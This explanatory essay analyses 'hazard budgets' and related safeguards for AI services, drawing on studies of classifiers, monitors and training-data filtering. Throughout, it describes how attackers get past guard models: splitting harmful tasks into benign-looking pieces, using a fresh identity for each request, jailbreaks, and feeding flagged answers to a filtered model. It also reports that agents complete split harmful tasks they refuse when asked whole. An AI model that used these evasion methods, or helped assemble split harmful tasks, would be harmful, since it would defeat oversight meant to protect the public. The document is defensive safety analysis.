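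Zhang found no reason based on real deployments for the common choice of ε = 10, which is roughly where the methods start to be useful. In published attacks at this setting, attackers trying to tell whether a document was in the collection did little better than guessing. But the guarantee would permit an almost perfect attack, so those results are evidence only about the systems and attacks tested, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

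A hazard budget has the same choice of scope, and a limit on each answer alone would do little against decomposition. The most useful system to copy is the one that uses its budget in advance, because it removes the protected material before the first query and then has no further budget use to track.

### A ledger that charges for departures

*Answer-Only Disclosure* still tracks a budget but needs no classifier, because it deducts from that budget for any departure from the public reference. A small model on the user's device reads the private document and shifts the cloud model's probabilities towards what the document supports, making smaller shifts as the budget runs low. The cloud model receives only material that the user has approved as public, such as the question.

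The approved material uses none of the budget, because the user has already agreed to disclose it. The guarantee relies on that decision and includes no check that the material is harmless. A hazard ledger would need a similar decision about which knowledge counts as public. If the service approved school chemistry, for example, any answer that followed from it would use none of the hazard budget, even if the answer helped with a dangerous project.

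Charging for every departure can also use a lot of the budget. In one test, the cloud model received school maths problems with the numbers hidden, and the device supplied them while the two models wrote the solution. With no limit on the budget, 75% of the answers were correct, at an average charge of about 71 nats. A limit of 64 nats reduced this to 49%, 32 nats to 6% and 16 nats to 1%. The numbers were the only secret, but with the smaller of two device models, about 70% of the charge came from other tokens. A hazard ledger that compared a strong model with a weaker one would probably also charge users for better explanations and different wording, as well as for dangerous content.

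### Sending unflagged queries to a fallback model

A hazard budget could meet the stricter condition by using two models. The service would train a fallback model without the dangerous material and let it answer all unflagged queries at no charge. Flagged queries would go to the full model and cost one unit each. (Some services do nearly the opposite and send flagged requests to a weaker model.)

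Using a fallback model for unflagged queries limits what leaks when the classifier misses a hazardous one. The answer can draw only on what the fallback can provide, whereas a full model that answered everything would reveal its knowledge without charging the budget. In the bound for selective charging, U is the most that an unflagged answer can leak. U is zero for any fact that the fallback lacks and cannot work out, so the term nU is also zero for that fact, however many questions the user asks.

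Most classifier errors would then affect answer quality. A scientist whose question goes unflagged might get a poor reply from the fallback. The service could offer to send the question to the full model, using one unit of the budget. Ordinary users would rarely need the full model if the fallback were nearly as good on everything else.

The service should choose between the models from the prompt alone. If it ran both models and used the fallback's token whenever they agreed, which would be closer to DPSparseVoteRAG, the user could learn from each switch to the full model where the fallback's knowledge ends. Noise could not hide the switches as it does in the document systems, where one document controls only one vote.

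### What filtered training removes

Such a fallback depends on how well developers can remove a subject from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from sensitive biology papers, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They measured the effect with questions about facts that relate to biological weapons but are not themselves dangerous.

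The filtered models did no better than chance when the test did not list possible answers. Multiple-choice questions were less conclusive, partly because models can pick up clues from the options. In the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

They also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This resistance matters most for models that people can download, because users of a hosted fallback could retrain it only if the service let them.

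Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but a fallback requires a second training run. O'Brien and colleagues mention an arrangement that needs only one, in which a provider runs a filtered model and gives trusted users access to a separate database of dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. A hazard budget could count how often a user consults that database. The dangerous material would sit outside the model, as the private documents do in DPSparseVoteRAG, and the service could record exactly when an answer had used it.

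In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the model either was not trained to predict them or saw a placeholder instead.

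Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. Trained with placeholders, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about biology, other sciences or the humanities. They did get somewhat worse at predicting the text of biology papers, which is a finer measure, and filtering by token caused less of this loss than filtering by document.

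Within the filtered subject, a judge model rated the filtered model's answers to common health questions as ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. A fallback with this gap would be useless to anyone asking a harmless question about that subject. The training filter and the hazard classifier therefore need to cover the same material. If the filter removes more than the classifier flags, honest users get bad answers. Hazardous answers don't count against the budget if the filter removes less.

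Broad filters make that harder. In the final training stage, O'Brien and colleagues' word list removed about 9% of the documents, but a classifier labeled nearly half of those acceptable for use.

Filtering training data is also the usual safeguard for models that work with genes and proteins. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the durability of this protection was untested before the paper's own experiments, so the results for language models may not apply to these systems.

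### What a fallback can still contribute

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts to answer on their own but easy with a particular passage, and the filtered models did well when given the passage. An extra safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text largely prevented this. However, no model withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

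Under a hazard budget, the passage could come from the full model. A user could use part of the budget to get one flagged answer, paste it into a new conversation, and ask the fallback to explain it, check the arithmetic or suggest what went wrong. Reworking an earlier answer adds no leakage under Glukhov and colleagues' measure, but it can still give the user a great deal of the help that the budget is supposed to limit. To prevent this, the classifier would have to flag the pasted text, so its mistakes would matter again. Web search raises the same problem, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could read the same pages without the model.

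A filtered model may also infer information missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from scraps of French in English pages. Both filtering studies used small models and mainly tested recall, so they provide little evidence about whether a much larger model could infer a missing fact. It is encouraging that filters were found to remove more from larger models, but larger models are also usually better at reasoning.

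The fallback also keeps its general abilities, because nobody would use it without them. It can teach ordinary laboratory methods, write and correct computer code, translate, plan a schedule and compare suppliers. A person with a harmful project may need all of these, and none would count against the budget. The fallback therefore gives more protection against projects that rely more on specialised knowledge. Someone who lacks one rare fact about a pathogen might be stuck. But Brown and colleagues describe job applicants with false identities who needed nothing that a filter would remove, and the fallback would write all their cover letters without using any of the budget.

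## Experiments on harm assembled from unflagged answers

A hazard budget limits only what its classifier flags, so its usefulness against a task split into pieces depends on how many of the pieces are flagged. Several research groups have tried such tasks on language models protected by guard models, which are smaller models trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. None of these groups tested a hazard budget, but their flag counts show how quickly one would run out.

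### What ten charges would buy

Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure of leakage on multiple-choice questions from a public collection used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Domain experts did not consider the questions explicitly dangerous, so the researchers kept only those that a guard model flagged when the questions were asked directly. This left 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on computer security.

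A small attacking model tried to answer each question with help from a model about ten times its size. It could send up to six requests in two rounds of three, and it saw the first three answers before writing the second round. Guard models screened every request and answer, and if they flagged either one, the attacker got nothing back from that exchange. The researchers then calculated the leakage. They also ran a jailbreak, a method that keeps rewriting a forbidden request until the larger model complies.

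Decomposition leaked more information than the jailbreak on average and triggered the guards less often. In one biology example, the attacking model initially assigned 10% probability to the correct answer and 84% to a wrong one. After receiving answers to three plain factual questions, it assigned 98.5% to the correct one, a leakage of about 2.25 nats.

The 2025 conference paper shows its averages as charts. The 2024 preprint by Glukhov and colleagues gives numbers for a simpler set-up, with one guard model and only biology and chemistry. The table below gives the biology results, and its last column is a cutoff of ten divided by the flags per attempt.

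| Method | Attacking model | Leakage per attempt | Flags per attempt | Attempts before the tenth charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.03 | about 330 |
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.34 | about 29 |
| Jailbreak | Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.13 | about 77 |
| Jailbreak | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 1.15 | about 9 |

In the first row, a budget of ten flagged answers would last about 330 attempts, each on a different question. An attempt typically took six exchanges, so a service that counted every exchange against that budget would cut the attacker off during the second attempt. With natural logarithms, a leakage of 0.59 corresponds to an attacker going from a blind guess among four options to about 63% confidence.

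Under a hazard budget that charges only for flags, an attacker benefits more from avoiding flags than from gaining more per question. Mistral gained more from each question than Llama, but Llama could ask so many more questions before the tenth charge that its total leakage would be about seven times as high.

These figures are calculated from experiments on 2024 models, and the most striking one uses a flag rate rounded to 0.03. The actual rate could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.035, which gives a range of about 290 to 400 attempts. A hazard budget would also leak slightly more than the experiment did, because it would release the first ten flagged answers, which the experiment withheld.

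The same numbers give a rough estimate of U, the most that an unflagged answer can leak in the bound for selective charging. A leakage of 0.59 over six exchanges averages about 0.1 per exchange, nearly all of it from unflagged answers. That average is thousands of times the 0.00001 nats allowed per answer in the earlier example with 100,000 free answers.

Decomposition sometimes failed because the attacking model's questions left out context that the larger model needed, which happened often in computer security. It also failed when the forbidden answer was a single fact that nobody could work out from related facts. The attacking model then sometimes requested the fact directly, and a classifier can catch that kind of request. A hazard budget therefore probably limits access to isolated facts better than to conclusions that someone can reach by reasoning.

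Glukhov and colleagues used a training method meant to make one of the larger models forget hazardous material. The model's score on the whole question collection fell from 66% to 37.5% (guessing would give 25%), but decomposition worked about as well against it as before. The method suppresses knowledge after training, which O'Brien and colleagues found less durable than filtering the training data, and Glukhov and colleagues lacked the resources to tune it. Even so, the result is discouraging for fallback models, because a low score on direct questions does not show that a model has nothing useful to contribute.

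### Flag rates in 2026

Newer guard models still flag few of the pieces. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that can operate databases, messaging systems and file storage. The tasks included data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, averaging six. Three guard models then judged every subtask separately and labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them benign.

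At those rates, a whole task produces 0.16 to 0.21 flags, so ten charges would last for about 50 to 60 tasks. This is between the 29 and 330 attempts calculated for decomposition with the two attacking models of 2024, and still around 30 times as many tasks as if every subtask incurred a charge. The older and newer figures are hard to compare because the subject matter and the way of splitting tasks also changed.

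The researchers checked 150 of the subtasks by hand and agreed with the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time, so a more careful reading of each request on its own would not have flagged many more. Guard models are trained roughly to detect whether a request is harmful as it stands, whereas a hazard classifier has to detect when a harmless-looking request is relevant to a dangerous goal.

The agents' own refusals also fell when tasks were split. Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Six of them refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they saw the whole request, but refused any part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks when these were split. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 43% to 68% of the split ones. A weak model with its safety training removed refused nothing and completed none of the whole tasks, so the stronger agents supplied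 ability that the attacker lacked.

### Judging the history

A hazard budget records only how many queries crossed the threshold. Other defences store the queries and evaluate them together.

Brown and colleagues' 2025 paper tested a defence of this kind against guard models that judge one request at a time. They generated 4,800 questions and kept the few that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without safety training could answer. Fifty of these were about biology. GPT-5 refused nearly all of them when asked directly and got 1.3% right. When a weak model split the questions into parts and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 51% right, although its own guesses were close to random.

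The researchers then tested whether a guard model could distinguish pieces of these questions from pieces of similar questions that models answer freely. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. An off-the-shelf guard model scored 0.60 on single requests. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreaks.

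Their alternative keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however long ago the user sent them. With every new request, a model reads the whole list and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the service refuses all further requests from that user. In simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests, reading the list raised the AUC of the retrained guard from 0.76 to 0.79 and that of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The list therefore helped more when the model reading it was better at connecting requests.

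This design can use evidence that a hazard budget ignores. Suppose a user sends 30 queries that each score 0.4 against a threshold of 0.5. The budget charges nothing, but the monitor can read all 30 moderately suspicious requests together. A budget could imitate this by charging a fraction of a unit for low scores, but harmless queries would then add up too. At a hundredth of a unit each, 10,000 of them would use 100 units. The monitor avoids this problem because many unrelated requests do not look like a plan.

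The design still depends on single-request scores to choose which 30 requests to keep, so a piece that looks entirely innocent may never reach the list. It also relies on each person using only one account. Brown and colleagues found that false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests were a smaller share of a user's history.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that scores each request and groups it with similar ones from all users, not just the same account. When enough suspicion builds up within a group, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. The monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

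They hid split-up computer security tasks among ordinary coding and web conversations and compared the results with a monitor that sees one conversation at a time:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouped conversations | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
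| 100 | Grouped conversations | 66% | 1.5% |

Grouping helps, but the error rates are high for a service with many users. Refusing 1.5% of the 27,200 harmless conversations means about 400 wrongful refusals, compared with 272 harmful conversations in total. Grouping's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic would contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. An attack counted as caught once the monitor refused any of its requests, but that refusal may come too late to prevent the harm.

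A check on a whole session did better in a narrower field. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, caught all 180 split-up attacks in its test. The paper warns that a perfect score is evidence about splitting only where the attack would have passed the check on single items, and that it does not limit how often the system could miss kinds of splitting it does not model. False alarms also depended heavily on one design choice in a detector. An earlier version flagged 21.7% of harmless controls, and the final version flagged none.

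*TwinGate* reports the best result for mixed traffic. The system uses no account information and learns to place requests that serve the same harmful purpose near each other, even when their subjects differ. It recognised more than 76% of the harmful purposes it had not seen in training, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The paper's first author, Bowen Sun, then led a study that tested the same system against a harder kind of harmless request.

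### A ledger with perfect relevance labels

That study, by Sun and colleagues, comes closest to testing a hazard budget. One of its policies ignores requests unrelated to a dangerous task and keeps a record of the rest.

The researchers built programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran them only in an isolated environment. Each task needs two to six functions. Commercial models refuse the whole task, and the attacker's own model cannot complete it alone, but the service supplies each function when asked for it separately. Automatic tests confirm that the functions work and that together they complete the task.

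The main test set has 91 tasks and 365 functions. The researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for these functions, at least ten per function. Each request places the function in an innocent setting, and the automatic tests confirm that the answer would have served the attacker equally well. Honest users in the experiment differ from the attacker only in that none of them collects all the functions of a task. A further 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from real chatbot conversations, represent unrelated traffic.

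A defence counted as usable if it wrongly blocked at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The experiments tested eight realistic defences, including adaptations of TwinGate and of the grouping monitor. With one attempt per function, 97.6% of attacks succeeded against the best usable defence. Three others lowered the success rate to about 94% but blocked too many matched requests. The remaining four blocked almost no attacks.

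TwinGate was among those four. At settings chosen to meet only the 1% limit, it blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. It did poorly partly because the adapted version read only the first few percent of each long request. After the researchers corrected this, it still blocked nothing within the limits. The four defences that used a language model as judge all used a small one, with 2 billion parameters, so stronger judges might recognise more of the relevant requests.

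To find out how much better recognition could help, Sun and colleagues gave one further policy an exact map from every request to the function it supplies. This policy makes no missed charges and no false charges. It records each function it releases, and blocks a request only when the answer would complete the set for some dangerous task. They ran it in two ways:

| Ledger | Attacks that succeed | Matched harmless requests blocked |
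|---|---|---|
| One for all users | 0% | 22–25% |
| One for each visible identity | 100% | 0% |

The shared ledger fails because it adds up functions that different people requested. A task in the main set needs four functions on average. Once honest users have together obtained three, the ledger has to refuse everyone who asks for the fourth, whatever their reason. It then refuses roughly one matched request in four, which is close to the measured rate.

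Separate ledgers avoid this because no honest user completes a set. But the attacker in this test used a new identity for each request, so each ledger recorded only one function. A hazard budget with one allowance per account would also keep separate records. Even with perfect labels, and every relevant request charged correctly, no account would come near its limit.

### What protection costs honest users

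Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any defence can do in this position. Suppose ten people ask for the same function and one of them is the attacker. If no information available to the service distinguishes them, a rule that blocks the attacker with probability r also blocks each of the other nine with probability r. Stopping the attacker half the time would therefore block an average of 4.5 honest requests.

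An attack fails if it lacks even one function, so the service should concentrate on the function that the fewest honest people want. Let D be the number of honest requests for that function, added up over all the tasks. Let B be the number of honest requests that the service is prepared to block. The lowest rate of successful attacks it can guarantee across all the tasks is then

1 − B/D,

or zero if B is larger than D. The service can reach this limit with a single random draw. With probability B/D it blocks every request for the chosen function of each task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

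In the main test set, stopping every attack would require blocking D = 1,998 of the 11,393 matched requests, or 17.5%. The 1% limit allows only about 114 blocks (B), so B/D is 0.057 and about 94% of attacks succeed, even against a defender with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request supplies. The shared ledger does somewhat worse than this ideal because it must block or allow each request as it arrives, before it is clear which function will be least in demand.

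The formula assumes that attackers and honest users look alike to the service, and the result changes greatly if they do not. When honest requests for a function keep coming from one recognisable group and the attacker's request comes from a new one, blocking newcomers stops every attack and wrongly blocks about 0.8% of matched requests. The formula also allows only one attempt per function. In the experiments, allowing another attempt after a block removed most of the protection that defences within the limits had provided.

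The 1% limit is debatable. It applies to honest people who want a function that is also useful for an attack, and they may be a tiny share of a service's users. In one of the simulations, they sent 0.061% of the harmless requests. If a shared ledger blocked a quarter of those, it would refuse fewer than 2 in 10,000 harmless requests overall. A company might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, although all the refusals would fall on the people who want such functions.

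Nobody knows how common such requests are in real traffic. The study's tasks are synthetic and all concern programming, where many people need the same building blocks. For a rare step in work with a pathogen, D might be very small, and blocking everyone who asks might inconvenience only a few laboratories.

### Two ways to fail

A hazard budget can fail because its classifier misses that a request is relevant to the hazard. It can also fail when the classifier detects the relevance, because the request would be just as relevant coming from an honest user. *Hidden in Plain Sight* and the flag counts from 2024 mainly show the first problem. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) gives a clear example of the second, in which the same question can belong to a project on cleaning safety or to one on an improvised weapon.

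Sun and colleagues measured separately how well defences recognised requests relevant to a dangerous task and how well they told an attacker's requests from honest ones. The scores from five of the eight defences distinguished requests for the task's functions from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. Recognising relevance was therefore fairly easy here, though the requests shared a style and real ones would be more varied. When the same scores had to separate the attacker's requests from honest requests for the same functions, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

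Several scores at first seemed almost perfect at this second job because a 162-character passage opened every harmless request and none of the attacker's original ones. When the researchers deleted the passage, the difference disappeared. Without this check, they could have reported an excellent defence that detected only how they had written their examples.

Better classifiers reduce missed relevance, and so does looking at the history, because a piece that looks innocent alone may look relevant beside the others. Neither can establish who ends up with an answer. The service could receive exactly the same requests from three people who each want one function as from one person with three accounts who wants all three. Any rule that uses only those requests has to treat the two cases alike.

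Knowing which answers reach the same person is enough to solve the problem in principle. Sun and colleagues compared their policies with an ideal monitor that has this information. It blocks only the request that would complete a set, stops every task, and never blocks an honest user. This is consistent with the encouraging results for monitors with access to a whole conversation or session, which covered most of what the attacker would combine in those tests. Sun and colleagues suggest that a service could get closer to this ideal with reliable identity checks, payment, or special authorisation for sensitive functions, though these measures would somewhat reduce privacy and access.

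A hazard budget would benefit from the same information. It could then charge everyone for equally relevant requests without deciding who is honest, and someone who needs one function for a legitimate project would rarely reach the limit. But the cutoff would have to be lower than the number of pieces in the smallest dangerous task. Even with a perfect classifier and one account per person, a cutoff of c = 10 would let all 91 tasks through, because none needs more than six functions.

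## Deployed classifiers: false charges and what a flag triggers

Real classifiers sometimes flag harmless queries, and each false charge uses a unit of the hazard budget that an honest user may need later. Anthropic and OpenAI already run classifiers over their traffic to catch dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and computer security. These classifiers don't charge a budget, but their published error rates give some idea of how long a budget would last.

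### How long ten charges would last

If a classifier flags harmless queries at a rate r, a budget of c charges lasts for c/r harmless queries on average. Ten charges last for about 2,000 queries at a rate of 0.5% and about 20,000 at 0.05%.

Anthropic's figures are mostly within that range or better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the company's original design, in which one classifier screens prompts and another screens answers. The design raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai. It also increased computation by 23.7%.

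*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. The system ran for a month as a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring live queries without affecting the answers. It flagged 0.05% of the queries.

They compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. However, their own figures for the older design put its refusal rate at 0.073%, and two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one:

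| System | Share flagged | Ten charges last about |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, as published in 2025 | 0.38% of conversations | 2,600 conversations |
| Original design, in the 2026 comparison | 0.073% of queries | 13,700 queries |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 0.038% of queries | 26,300 queries |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% of queries | 27,800 queries |
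| Final system | 0.050% of queries | 20,000 queries |

A flag rate depends on the threshold and the traffic as well as the classifier's quality, so the same design can have very different rates. The rates in the table include any correctly flagged queries, so the false-flag rates are slightly lower.

Some users would run out much sooner than the average. At a false-charge rate of 0.05%, a person who sends 10,000 harmless queries would get five false charges on average, but about 3% of these people would get ten or more, enough to exhaust their budgets. In a service with a million such users, that is about 32,000 people. AI agents would also use up a budget faster, because one task can involve hundreds of requests. If each task takes 500, 20,000 requests cover only 40 tasks.

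### How much they catch

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 (its safety report on the model) describes a two-stage check for biological hazards. A fast topic classifier decides whether a message concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor decides which category of threat the answer belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see the answer.

OpenAI measured the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor by recall, the share of target cases that a classifier catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI chose to favour recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

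Precision depends on the mix of cases in the test, so it can't be used alone to work out how long a budget would last. If half of the monitor's examples were hazardous, these figures mean that it flagged about 46% of the harmless ones, and ten charges would last for about 22 harmless queries. If only a tenth were hazardous, it flagged about 5% of the harmless ones, and ten charges would last for about 200.

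Hazardous queries are presumably much rarer in real traffic. Suppose they are one in 100,000, and a classifier catches 95% of them while flagging 0.05% of harmless queries. There would then be about 50 false charges for every correct one. Most people who ran out of budget would therefore have done nothing wrong, even with a classifier that looks excellent in tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the combined system has a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for computer security, but gives no matching false-flag rate. This recall would be high enough for a budget if queries resembled those in the tests, since an attacker would incur ten charges after about 11 biology queries or 12 security queries. Queries that look harmless are harder to catch. Guard models flagged only about 3% of the harmless-looking subtasks that Kothamasu and colleagues tested.

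The same card reports that, for computer security, the system caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt, 79.8% from the answer and 80.6% overall. If these figures cover the same examples, the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases, since independent misses would have put the combined rate at about 95%. A hazard budget that scored both the prompt and the answer might therefore gain little there over one that scored only the answer. In biology, the checks caught 87.7% and 89.7% separately and 94.8% together, so combining them helped more.

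People who try to get past the classifiers sometimes succeed. Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, the testers found one serious weakness and no method that answered all eight target questions in detail. That is a strong result, but the researchers counted a weakness as serious only if it produced detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. An attack that obtained five would not have counted, although five uncharged answers could matter a great deal to a hazard budget.

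Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute did better against GPT-5.6, finding universal jailbreaks for computer security in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find more like them. Unlike real attackers, the testers could see how the safeguards classified each attempt.

None of these tests can count the harmful queries that nobody noticed. OpenAI built its test set from invented examples, borderline cases in real traffic, and conversations that its investigators had already identified. A company can count the flags in its traffic exactly, but to count the misses it would have to examine queries that the classifier passed. If one query in 100,000 is hazardous and the classifier catches 95% of those, one query in two million is a miss. Reviewers would need to read about six million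 randomly chosen unflagged queries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, assuming they recognised it.

### Why an average misleads

A classifier for biological hazards is much more likely to flag a virologist's harmless questions than a cook's. Suppose specialists send 1% of a service's queries, and the classifier falsely flags 4% of theirs but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The average false-flag rate is still 0.05%, but specialists would receive about 80% of the false charges. At 50 queries a day, a budget of ten charges would last a cook more than five years and a virologist five days.

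A rate of 4% is realistic for harmless questions about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards refused 4.7% of benign requests. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 1%. In return, refusals of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse rose from 66.2% to 82.9%. If every refusal of a benign request were a charge, ten charges would have lasted for 1,000 such requests with the older model and about 210 with the newer one. (The test also counted evasive answers as refusals, so not all of these came from a classifier.)

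Two classifiers with the same average flag rate can also treat specialists differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity, with classifiers that are separate language models. They set each to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others did.

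Many of the flags that specialists receive are correct by the company's standards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company's biology classifier deliberately covers dual-use subjects and a safety margin of requests that are very probably benign. Flagging a virologist's legitimate question about a dual-use method is therefore correct for Anthropic, but it would be a false charge against a hazard budget. A service could report a very low false-positive rate while charging virologists for most of what they ask. If it charged for 80% of their questions, a budget of ten charges would run out after about 12 questions.

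Improvements in a classifier may not reach these users either. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on a more detailed set of rules, which cut biology-related flags by about 85% in its tests. With that many fewer flags, a budget would last more than six times as long. But the improvement was mostly for health and educational questions and clinical work. The classifier still flagged virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic wrote that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

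Security specialists are in a similar position. Anthropic tells users on its support pages to expect frequent flags on Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, even though both can help with routine security tasks. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in computer security for Fable 5.1 because that model was more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks in which defenders write a small test attack to confirm that a flaw is real. If each task it did not complete used one charge, a budget of ten charges would last for about ten tasks.

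Flags can also affect people who work in neither field. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to computer security, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

### A higher cutoff, refills or vetting

The simplest remedy is to raise the cutoff. The virologist with a 4% flag rate sends about 12,500 queries in a working year and would incur about 500 false charges. A cutoff of 500 would prevent the interruption, but it would also give an attacker 500 flagged answers, and no task in the experiment by Sun and colleagues needed more than six pieces.

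Refilling the budget every month would help people who are only occasionally flagged by mistake. A cook who had used all ten charges would get ten more within a month. At about 42 false charges a month, the virologist would still lose access after the first week. Over a year, a patient attacker could collect 120 flagged answers.

Human reviewers could also refund false charges. A service with 100 million queries a day and a flag rate of 0.05% would have 50,000 flags to review daily. If each person reviewed 200 a day, the service would need 250 reviewers, who would spend most of their time confirming that harmless queries were harmless. It could reduce the work by reviewing only accounts close to the cutoff. But to judge a dual-use question, a reviewer would need to know who is asking and why, which may not be clear from the query.

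Vetting provides that information. In 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page directs security teams and life scientists to separate verification programmes. OpenAI's similar programmes give vetted users more help with dual-use work but still monitor them and block the most dangerous requests.

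OpenAI's vetted access programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the test-attack tasks from 2.4% to 92%. With this access, the model still completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary security work, so the programme did not remove all the safeguards.

Vetting makes access depend on a person's credentials and willingness to give up some privacy. OpenAI lets individuals apply for its security programme, but its biology programme is for organisations, so an independent biologist may be unable to get access. A vetted person can also misuse their access, and an outsider can steal the account. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

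A hazard budget would work better with vetting. The service could keep a cutoff of five for the public and give a verified virologist 500 charges a year, limited to virology. A thief who took over the account could use only what remained of the 500, whereas an exemption from the classifiers would set no such limit.

### What a flag triggers today

A flag on a deployed system can lead to several responses, and none of them works quite like a charge:

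| Response | What the user receives | Effect on later requests |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | The full answer, if the check clears it | None |
| Refusal | No answer, or only general information | None by itself |
| Weaker model | That model's answer | None by itself |
| Action against the account | Depends on the case | Closer monitoring, tighter limits or a ban |
| Charge to a hazard budget | The full answer, until the cutoff | One unit less to spend |

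**Second checks.** In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores and refuses about one in 110 escalated exchanges. Because so little traffic needs the larger classifier, Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar arrangement, in which a detector pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it may continue.

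A hazard budget should deduct a unit only after the larger classifier confirms the probe's flag. If a flag from the probe were enough, a budget of ten units would last about 180 queries instead of 20,000. The second check reduces false charges, but it cannot catch a hazardous query that the probe never escalated.

For some content, even one flagged answer is too many, so a service has to refuse from the start. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, which it considers unlikely to have legitimate uses. A budget would make more sense for OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology, which includes work on vaccines. The reasoning monitor already sorts answers into such categories, so a service could refuse the worst categories and charge different amounts for the rest.

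The model would then have to be willing to answer. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use biology, and such a model would refuse the virologist even if budget remained. A company using a hazard budget would need a more permissive version of its model for flagged queries, and would lose the protection of the model's own refusals when the classifier misses something.

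When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers sent flagged requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the service told the user each time. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It later replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. OpenAI lets GPT-5.6 users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

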